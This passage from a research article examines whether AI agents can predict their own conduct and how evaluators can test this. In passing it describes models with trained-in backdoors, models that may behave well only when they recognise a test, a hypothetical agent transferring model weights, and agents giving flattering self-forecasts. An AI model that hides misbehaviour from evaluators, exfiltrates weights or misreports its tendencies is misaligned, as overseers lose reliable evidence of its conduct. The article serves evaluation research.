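People make a similar mistake when they predict their own conduct. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) asked whether people who believe they are kinder than their peers think too well of themselves or too badly of others. In *The paradox of knowing*, Dunning (2013) describes an experiment in which students forecast whether they would buy a daffodil for charity. The students estimated that 56% of their peers would buy one, and 83% expected to buy one themselves, but only 43% did.

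The share of students who expected to buy a flower was 40 percentage points higher than the share who bought one, so some students must have predicted their own behaviour incorrectly. Their predictions about peers were 13 points too high.

Dunning reports that, even setting aside people's tendency to overestimate how likely they are to act, they are little better than their peers at predicting which of them will. In a study of voting, people's predictions of their own behaviour correlated with whether they voted at 0.51, compared with 0.48 for predictions by peers who knew just five facts about each person's view of the election. Blandfort and Pawar similarly found that asking a language model about AI agents in general predicted its behaviour about as well as asking it about itself, and the answers were less flattering.

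People also tend to ignore the effect of circumstances when they predict their own behaviour. In another experiment Dunning describes, people said they would be about 90% likely to help someone pick up spilled puzzle pieces, whether they were alone or in a group. They expected being in a group to lower other people's rate of helping from 72% to 50%. The actual rate fell from 50% to 23%. Similarly, a model might predict that it would never use a forbidden tool, however much pressure the scenario applies.

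People and models may give flattering predictions of their own conduct for different reasons. Dunning thinks that people give too much weight to their own intentions and character. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models repeat a description of AI assistants learned from text, since nothing in their ordinary training rewards them for tracking their own tendencies. A model could therefore give a flattering answer without wanting to look good.

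### Dispositions added by training

To test whether models can describe themselves correctly, a researcher can train a disposition into a model and then ask the model about it. The researcher knows the correct answer, and the model cannot have learned it from text written before the training.

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, fine-tuned models on examples of particular habits, such as making risky economic choices or steering a user towards saying a certain word. The examples never described the habits, but the models could describe them when asked afterwards, even with no examples in the prompt. They could also attribute different habits to different personas they had learned.

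The researchers also trained models with backdoors, which make a model behave unusually only when a certain trigger appears. Even without seeing the trigger, the models could sometimes report that they had a backdoor, but by default they could not state what the trigger was. A developer could treat such a report as a warning but could not use it alone to forecast when the behaviour will occur.

Plunkett, Reddy and Morris (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested more precise reports. They fine-tuned models to choose between options, such as two flats, using randomly generated weights for features like natural light and quiet. In the simplest form of such a rule, each option's value is the weighted sum of its features:

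$$V(\text{option})=\sum_k w_k x_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the option's score on feature $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight the model gives that feature. Suppose flat A scores 9 for light and 3 for quiet, and flat B scores 5 for light and 9 for quiet. A model that weights light at 0.8 and quiet at 0.2 values A at 7.8 and B at 5.8, so it chooses A. With the weights reversed, it values A at 4.2 and B at 8.2, so it chooses B.

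The models could report their learned weights with some accuracy. Further training on accurate reports improved their accuracy, and the improvement carried over to decisions that fine-tuning had not taught them to make.

Because the preference weights were random, a model could not have reported them reliably by repeating what it had read about chatbots or typical flat-hunters. But the fine-tuning that taught a model to prefer bright flats could also have taught it to describe itself as preferring them. The model could then repeat that stored description without drawing on whatever drives its choices.

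A variant of Binder and colleagues' changed-behaviour test could distinguish these explanations. Researchers would alter the internal features that drive a model's choices, without further training, and check whether its reports changed to match. Blandfort and Pawar favour the storage explanation for broad habits, because the computation for a single reply does not represent a rate across many situations. Their fine-tuned models also partly described their own earlier behaviour, which fits that explanation.

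These positive results are compatible with the failures to predict ordinary conduct. Fine-tuning can give a model a strong habit that appears in example after example. In the behavioural tests, a model must instead predict how its behaviour varies between conditions, often when one answer sounds better than another. A model might correctly describe itself as a risk-taker and still be unable to predict which situations would lead it to take risks.

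### Conduct in tests and in use

All these comparisons assume that a test shows how the model really behaves. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make that assumption false. Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of test scenarios as tests and misbehaves at rate $p_{\text{aware}}$ in those and $p_{\text{unaware}}$ in the rest. Its measured rate is then

$$p_{\text{test}} = a\,p_{\text{aware}} + (1-a)\,p_{\text{unaware}}$$

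If a model recognises 80% of the scenarios as tests, behaves perfectly in those and misbehaves in 10% of the others, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 2%. A forecast of 2% would be scored as correct, but the rate could be 10% in real use, where the model has no reason to suspect a test. A forecast of 10% would then be right for real use but would be scored as five times too high. The question that asks for the forecast may also look like a test, so the forecast can match the measured behaviour because the model suspected a test in both cases.

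When Blandfort and Pawar ran Anthropic's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action, with or without reasoning, in 480 runs of each version of each model. A forecast of 0% was therefore correct for this test. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the models were safe in these situations or had recognised them.

A model could also behave worse when it recognises a test. In the example of the agent that could transfer model weights, the prompt described both the sandbox and the file as fictional. A model that understood this might transfer the file but refuse to transfer a real one.

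Records from deployed agents would avoid much of this problem if someone had asked for the forecast in advance. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes about its models) for Claude 4 and Claude Mythos include revealed preferences, but on very few dimensions. These preferences are records of choices, not forecasts. None of the studies discussed here compares a deployed agent's forecast with what the agent later did, and it is unclear whether any developer's 2026 system card or incident report contains such a forecast.

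## How to test an agent and read the result

Most of the experiments so far cover short answers, single tasks or prepared scenarios. Zeng and colleagues caution that their benchmark does not capture deployed systems, whose behaviour may depend on long context, tools, memory and users who change their minds. An evaluator can still combine these experiments' methods to test one agent. Suppose an online shop uses a coding agent to fix bugs and wants to know whether the agent can predict which bugs it will fix.

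### Define the agent and the outcome

The evaluator starts by writing down everything that could affect what the agent does: the model version, instructions, tools, permissions, memory, sampling settings, and limits on time and spending. If any of these changes between the forecast and the run, the forecast is about a different agent.

The model's name is not enough to identify the version tested, because providers sometimes update a model without renaming it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

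Test results also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. Kaplan fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. Without reasoning, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. If the shop tests its agent with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money, the old forecasts and results no longer apply.

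The evaluator should restore the same saved copy of the agent's memory before each run, or the agent may remember how it solved the task last time. If the agent is meant to learn from its work in deployment, the evaluator can instead run a series of tasks in order and restore the memory only before repeating the series.

The outcome has to be something a third party can check without relying on the agent's account. For example, "The agent finishes within an hour, the hidden tests pass, and no file outside the payments folder has changed" leaves much less room for argument than "The agent fixes the bug".

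Even a precise answer key can be wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two sets of agent tasks. One was τ-bench, a simulated customer-service job, where earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26, the agents' calibration improved noticeably, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. People should therefore check a sample of both successes and failures, since checking only the failures would miss errors that helped the agent.

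If the forecast is about whether a change to the prompt would matter, the evaluator also has to decide how large an effect counts. *Would this change your answer?* ran each version of a prompt 30 times. It counted an effect as real if the behaviour rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and as absent if it moved by at most 15, and left out the cases in between. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the function's parameters were named "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min".

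With 30 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is at most about 13 percentage points, so a 50-point change is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the score covers only clear-cut effects, which may be the easiest to predict.

### Take the forecasts before the runs

The forecaster should see what the shop would have before it assigns the task: the bug report, the code, and a description of the agent's tools and instructions. Kaddour and colleagues did not let their forecasters run or edit the code, because an agent that could try a solution might judge the task by how its own attempt was going, or might see the test results in advance.

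The evaluator also has to decide how much reasoning to allow for each forecast. Barkan and colleagues allowed none on short tasks, which suits a researcher who wants to know what a model can predict without doing the work. The shop wants to know whether forecasts are worth their cost, so it should allow as much reasoning as it would pay for in practice. Collecting forecasts both ways would show how much they depend on working through the task.

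The evaluator should ask for a frequency, such as "If the agent attempted this task 100 times, in how many attempts would the hidden tests pass?", because the agent is then less likely to reply with a statement of policy. For conduct that reflects badly on the agent, the evaluator can also ask in which of two situations the agent is more likely to misbehave. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models only a description of the situation, answers to these comparisons had a correlation of 0.22 with behaviour, compared with 0.04 for answers to direct questions. The comparisons provided some information even where models had almost always denied misbehaviour when asked directly.

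An evaluator who tries many wordings and reports only the best result is often reporting luck. If the agent's predictions have zero skill under all 20 wordings tried, and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant at the 5% level. Blandfort and Pawar avoided this by choosing their questions and settings on one set of cases, then scoring them once on another. They also wrote down their main claims before scoring the second set, and three of the outcomes they expected did not appear.

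The evaluator should save every forecast before the first run, somewhere the acting agent cannot read it. The saved copy prevents anyone from revising a forecast afterwards, and keeping it hidden prevents the agent from acting to match it. If the agent has persistent memory, the evaluator should also delete the forecasting conversation from that memory.

### Choose the tasks and repeat them

A random sample of the shop's real bugs gives the best estimate of how the agent will do in ordinary use, but it may contain few of the cases that matter most, such as a bug that could charge customers twice or a task in a programming language new to the agent. The evaluator should add more of these cases and report them separately. If half the test tasks are unfamiliar but only a tenth of the real ones are, an overall average should weight the two groups by their shares of real work. Unpublished tasks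 are best, because a model may have read about the results of public benchmarks. Test tasks should also resemble ordinary work, since an agent that recognises a test may behave differently.

Rare harmful actions need their own analysis, because failing to predict them barely changes the Brier score. If an agent deletes data in 1% of runs, a forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.0100, and the correct forecast has 0.0099. Showing that an action is rare also takes many runs. If an agent does nothing harmful in 480 similar, independent runs, the true rate could still be about 0.6%. Supporting a forecast of less than 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs with no harmful actions.

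Running each task several times separates tasks the agent always fails from tasks it sometimes fails. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%, since an agent will encounter all of these in use. The shop could do the same if it specifies in the forecasting question whether such faults may occur. Otherwise, a forecast could be wrong just because the forecaster assumed the tools would work.

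The evaluator should treat all rewordings of a bug report as a single independent case in the statistics, because rewording a task does not create a new one. Kaplan wrote six versions of most questions and counted each original question as one case.

### Compare the forecasts with other predictors

The forecasts mean little until the evaluator compares them with predictions made in other ways. Each comparison tests something different:

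| Predictor | Information it uses | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The agent's overall success rate | The forecasts contain information about individual tasks |
| Statistical model of past behaviour | Simple features of past tasks, such as type and length, and their outcomes | The forecasts add to the agent's known strengths and weaknesses |
| Classifier that sees only the task | The full text of past tasks and their outcomes | The forecasts contain more than the classifier learned from the wording |
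| Another strong model | The same tasks, instructions and records as the agent | Asking this agent works better than asking that outsider, possibly because of privileged access |
| A human | The same material, and preferably experience with the agent | The forecasts improve on the judgement the shop would otherwise use |

Beating a weak rival predictor proves little, and a classifier trained on 30 past bugs will probably be weak. The evaluator should train all the fitted predictors on earlier tasks and test them on new ones. The evaluator should also give the rival's forecasts and the agent's the same opportunity to be corrected for overconfidence. If the evaluator fits a curve to the rival's probabilities but leaves the agent's as stated, the rival may win only because it is better calibrated.

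The shop needs to know how well its engineers can forecast the agent's success, whereas the human studies that Barkan and colleagues cite measured people's confidence in their own answers. Several engineers should make forecasts independently, because one person's score might reflect unusual skill or inexperience.

Giving an outside predictor access to a model's activations does not necessarily make it more accurate. *Would this change your answer?* gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for interpreting another model's activations and asked it to predict the effects of edits to that model's prompt. Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely stated that one caused the other.

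An agent's forecasts can be less accurate than a rival forecaster's and still contain information that the rival's lack. Blandfort and Pawar tested this by controlling for the average behaviour of other models. Predictions by models that had seen the exact test items still correlated with their own behaviour at 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). Self-reports based only on a description showed no detectable correlation after the same control (0.04, 95% interval −0.06 to 0.14). An evaluator can check whether combining the agent's forecast with the best rival's predicts the agent's behaviour on new tasks better than the rival's forecast alone. Any improvement may come from the agent understanding the task better than the rival does, rather than from self-knowledge.

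### How many tasks and runs

Suppose the shop wants to know whether its agent's forecasts beat a constant forecast of 50%, the agent's past success rate. All the numbers in this example are invented. The shop's bugs fall into four equally common types, and the agent confuses the two middle ones:

| True chance of success | Agent's forecast | Expected improvement in Brier score over 50% |
|---|---|---|
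| 90% | 70% | 0.12 |
| 60% | 30% | −0.08 |
| 40% | 70% | −0.08 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.12 |

On average, the agent improves the Brier score by 0.02, from 0.25 to 0.23. A flawless forecaster would improve on a constant forecast by 0.085, so the agent achieves about a quarter of the possible improvement.

To detect an average improvement of $\delta$ with $K$ runs per task, the evaluator needs approximately this many tasks:

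$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(V_{\text{task}}+\frac{V_{\text{run}}}{K}\right)$$

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The bracket splits the variance in the way Miller recommends. $V_{\text{task}}$ is the variance of the expected improvement between tasks, which is 0.01 here. $V_{\text{run}}$ is the average variance between runs of the same task. If the constant forecast is $h$, the agent's is $f$ and the true chance of success is $p$, one task's run variance is $4(h-f)^2p(1-p)$, which averages 0.0264 over the four types. For $\delta = 0.02$, the formula gives:

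| Runs per task | Tasks needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 714 | 714 |
| 2 | 455 | 910 |
| 5 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 20 | 222 | 4,440 |

The shop needs at least 196 tasks, however many times it repeats each one. With 100 tasks, the smallest improvement it could detect with 80% probability would be 0.053 if it ran each task once and 0.035 if it ran each task five times. The shop would probably fail to detect this agent's skill with a test of that size.

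The best number of repetitions depends on what a new task costs compared with another run. If preparing a task costs $c$ times as much as a run, the cheapest design has approximately

$$K=\sqrt{c\,\frac{V_{\text{run}}}{V_{\text{task}}}}$$

runs per task. If preparation costs ten times as much as a run, this gives about five runs per task. If the two cost the same, it gives about two. The shop may want more runs than this for other reasons, such as estimating how consistent the agent is on each bug.

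The evaluator needs more tasks if the tasks are related. Suppose the bugs come in groups of five from the same part of the code, and the improvements within a group correlate at 0.2. The evaluator must then multiply the number of tasks by $1+(5-1)\times0.2=1.8$, so the design with five runs needs 540 tasks instead of 300.

Showing that an agent predicts better than a strong rival usually takes more tasks than showing that it predicts better than a constant forecast. If the rival's forecasts are typically ten points from the agent's, instead of twenty as in this example, both variances fall to roughly a quarter. But if the agent's advantage also falls from 0.02 to 0.005, the shop needs about four times as many tasks. The evaluator should score both predictors on the same runs and analyse the difference task by task, because some of the random variation cancels.

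Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example of how pairing questions and averaging repeated answers make smaller differences in accuracy between two models detectable. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming questions, a typical pair of models had to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant if the evaluator ignored the pairing. Comparing the two models question by question reduced this to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well reduced it to between 2 and 4.

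The shop will not know its variances in advance, but a pilot with about 50 tasks and five runs each would give rough estimates. The evaluator should choose $\delta$ based on what improvement would be useful, not the improvement seen in the pilot. A small pilot can easily exaggerate the improvement, and a full test sized from that figure would be too small.

### Retest after a change

If the shop changes the model, the instructions or the tools, it needs new forecasts and runs. Kaplan recommends first comparing two independent samples from the unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise, and a later difference must be larger than that to be evidence of a change. If the retest detects no difference, the evaluator should report how large a change the test could have missed.

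Separate results for each kind of task are more informative than one overall score. In a preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan found that harmful training clearly shifted some of them but not the overall score. Similarly, the shop's agent might get better at forecasting bugs in its web pages and worse at forecasting bugs in its payment system, with no change in the average.

The evaluator can then compare the new forecasts with runs of both the old and the new agent. If the forecasts fit the old agent better, the agent's self-description is out of date. The evaluator should also compare the old forecasts with the new agent's runs to see whether the shop could have kept using those forecasts.

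Kaplan argues that nobody can detect such drift by asking the model, because the changed parameters also produce its description of itself. This is a good reason to run the agent again, but the description could still be accurate. When Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning, its predictions of its own behaviour partly shifted to match.

### What can produce a high score

An agent may get a low Brier score or high accuracy only because its behaviour varies little, in which case its skill will be close to zero.

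If the forecasts have skill, the agent may be using general knowledge of language models. To check, the evaluator asks the agent the same question about "capable AI agents in general" and asks other models to forecast the agent's success. If those forecasts are equally accurate, general knowledge is enough to explain the result. Tasks where this agent's results differ from other agents' are especially useful, because forecasts based on typical agents will be wrong on some of them.

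The agent may also simulate the task by working out a solution and judging whether it would pass. This is likely if its accuracy falls sharply when it has less room to reason, but not certain, because reasoning can also help it judge difficulty from general knowledge. Reading the reasoning may show whether the agent drafted a solution, although a model can also simulate a short answer without writing anything.

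Simulation and privileged access can occur together, because a model that simulates itself uses its own network, which an outsider cannot use. The strongest behavioural evidence for privileged access would be that a model predicts its own behaviour better than a nearly identical model trained on the same records does. This should hold in both directions, with each model predicting itself better than the other predicts it, and the self-predictions should follow later changes in behaviour that the records do not describe. Predicting itself better than one unrelated model does would be much weaker evidence.

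Finally, the agent may have adjusted its behaviour to fit its forecast. To test this, the evaluator can show the agent its forecast in a randomly chosen half of the runs. Suppose that, on tasks where the agent forecast an 80% chance of success, it succeeds 60% of the time when the forecast is hidden and 80% of the time when it is shown. Seeing the forecast has then influenced the result, and only the hidden runs measure how well the agent predicted its ordinary behaviour. If the agent's training rewarded accurate self-prediction, the evaluator should also check whether the agent's behaviour became more uniform during training.

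### What can produce a low score

A low score is not enough to conclude that an agent lacks self-knowledge. The following checks help to rule out other causes:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Run each task more often and estimate the noise ceiling | The score is already close to the best attainable |
| Poor questions | Have two people judge the same outcomes independently | They disagree, or find errors in the answer key |
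| Too little computation | Allow more reasoning before the forecast | The forecasts improve |
| Unwillingness to report | Ask about agents in general, or ask which of two cases is riskier | These replies predict behaviour better than direct answers do |
| A changed agent | Compare the forecasts with runs of the earlier version | They fit the earlier version better |

The results of these checks can be ambiguous. If an agent denies that it would ever misuse a tool but gives informative answers about agents in general, it may be reluctant to report on itself, or it may have reasonable beliefs about other agents and a false one about itself. Refusals are easier to interpret, but they can depend on the settings. Blandfort and Pawar found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused a question about its record on one conduct test with reasoning off but answered it with reasoning on.

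The direction of the errors can also reveal a bias. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, 62% of the forecasts and reviews of failed attempts gave at least a 70% chance of success, while only 11% of those for successful attempts gave less than a 30% chance. This imbalance suggests a general bias towards optimism. An evaluator can correct such a bias using past results, then check whether the corrected forecasts have skill. If they still have none after the other checks, the agent most likely lacks the information or cannot use it.

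### Accurate forecasts and reliable work

Whether an agent predicts itself well is a separate question from whether it works well. Consider two invented agents. Agent A succeeds at 90% of its tasks and always forecasts 90%. Agent B succeeds at half of its tasks, forecasting 95% for every task it goes on to complete and 5% for every task it goes on to fail. Skill here is the base-rate predictor's Brier score minus the agent's, so higher is better:

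| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 50% |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
| Base-rate predictor's Brier score | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Skill | 0 | About 0.25 |
| Results on 100 tasks if it must attempt all | 90 successes, 10 failures | 50 successes, 50 failures |
| Results on 100 tasks if it may decline | 90 successes, 10 failures | 50 successes, 0 failures |

B predicts itself far better than A does, but A is the better choice if the agent must attempt every task. If the agent can decline tasks, the choice depends on the cost of a failure. Suppose each success is worth \$1 and each failure costs \$$c$. On 100 tasks, A earns $90-10c$ dollars and B earns 50, so B is the better choice when a failure costs more than \$4. Above \$9, A would lose money on average on each task it accepts, while B would still earn \$50.

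Using both agents could be better than choosing one. The shop could offer every task to B first and give A the 50 that B declines. If A also succeeds at 90% of those, the two agents complete 95 of the 100 tasks, compared with 90 for A alone. The gain shrinks if A's failures are concentrated among the tasks B declines, and if all ten are, the total is 90, the same as for A alone.

A's skill of zero could also have two very different causes. Every task may have a 90% chance of success, in which case no forecast made beforehand could do better. Or A may always succeed at 90% of the tasks and always fail at the other 10%, without being able to tell them apart. In the second case, another predictor might learn to recognise the failures. Repeated runs can distinguish the two, using the measure of consistency that Rabanser and colleagues define for $T$ tasks with observed success rates $\hat p_t$:

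$$C_{\text{out}}=1-\frac{4}{T}\sum_{t}\hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t)$$

With many runs, the first version of A scores 0.64 and the second scores 1. The second version gets a perfect score even though it fails some tasks every time, so consistency alone does not show that an agent works well.

Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as a combination of consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. In their tests of models released over about two years, reliability improved much less than accuracy. Calibration improved noticeably, but on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks, agents did not get noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. The agents gave their confidence after finishing the work, so these last two results concern judgements of completed tasks rather than predictions of their own future behaviour.

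How much an agent's failures matter also depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable if it works alone. A fits that description. B could work alone more safely if it can decline tasks and its forecasts stay accurate on new ones.

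None of these scores measures how much damage a failure does. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%. Even if the shop's agent correctly forecasts a 1% chance that it will delete the customer database, the shop should not give it permission to delete the database.
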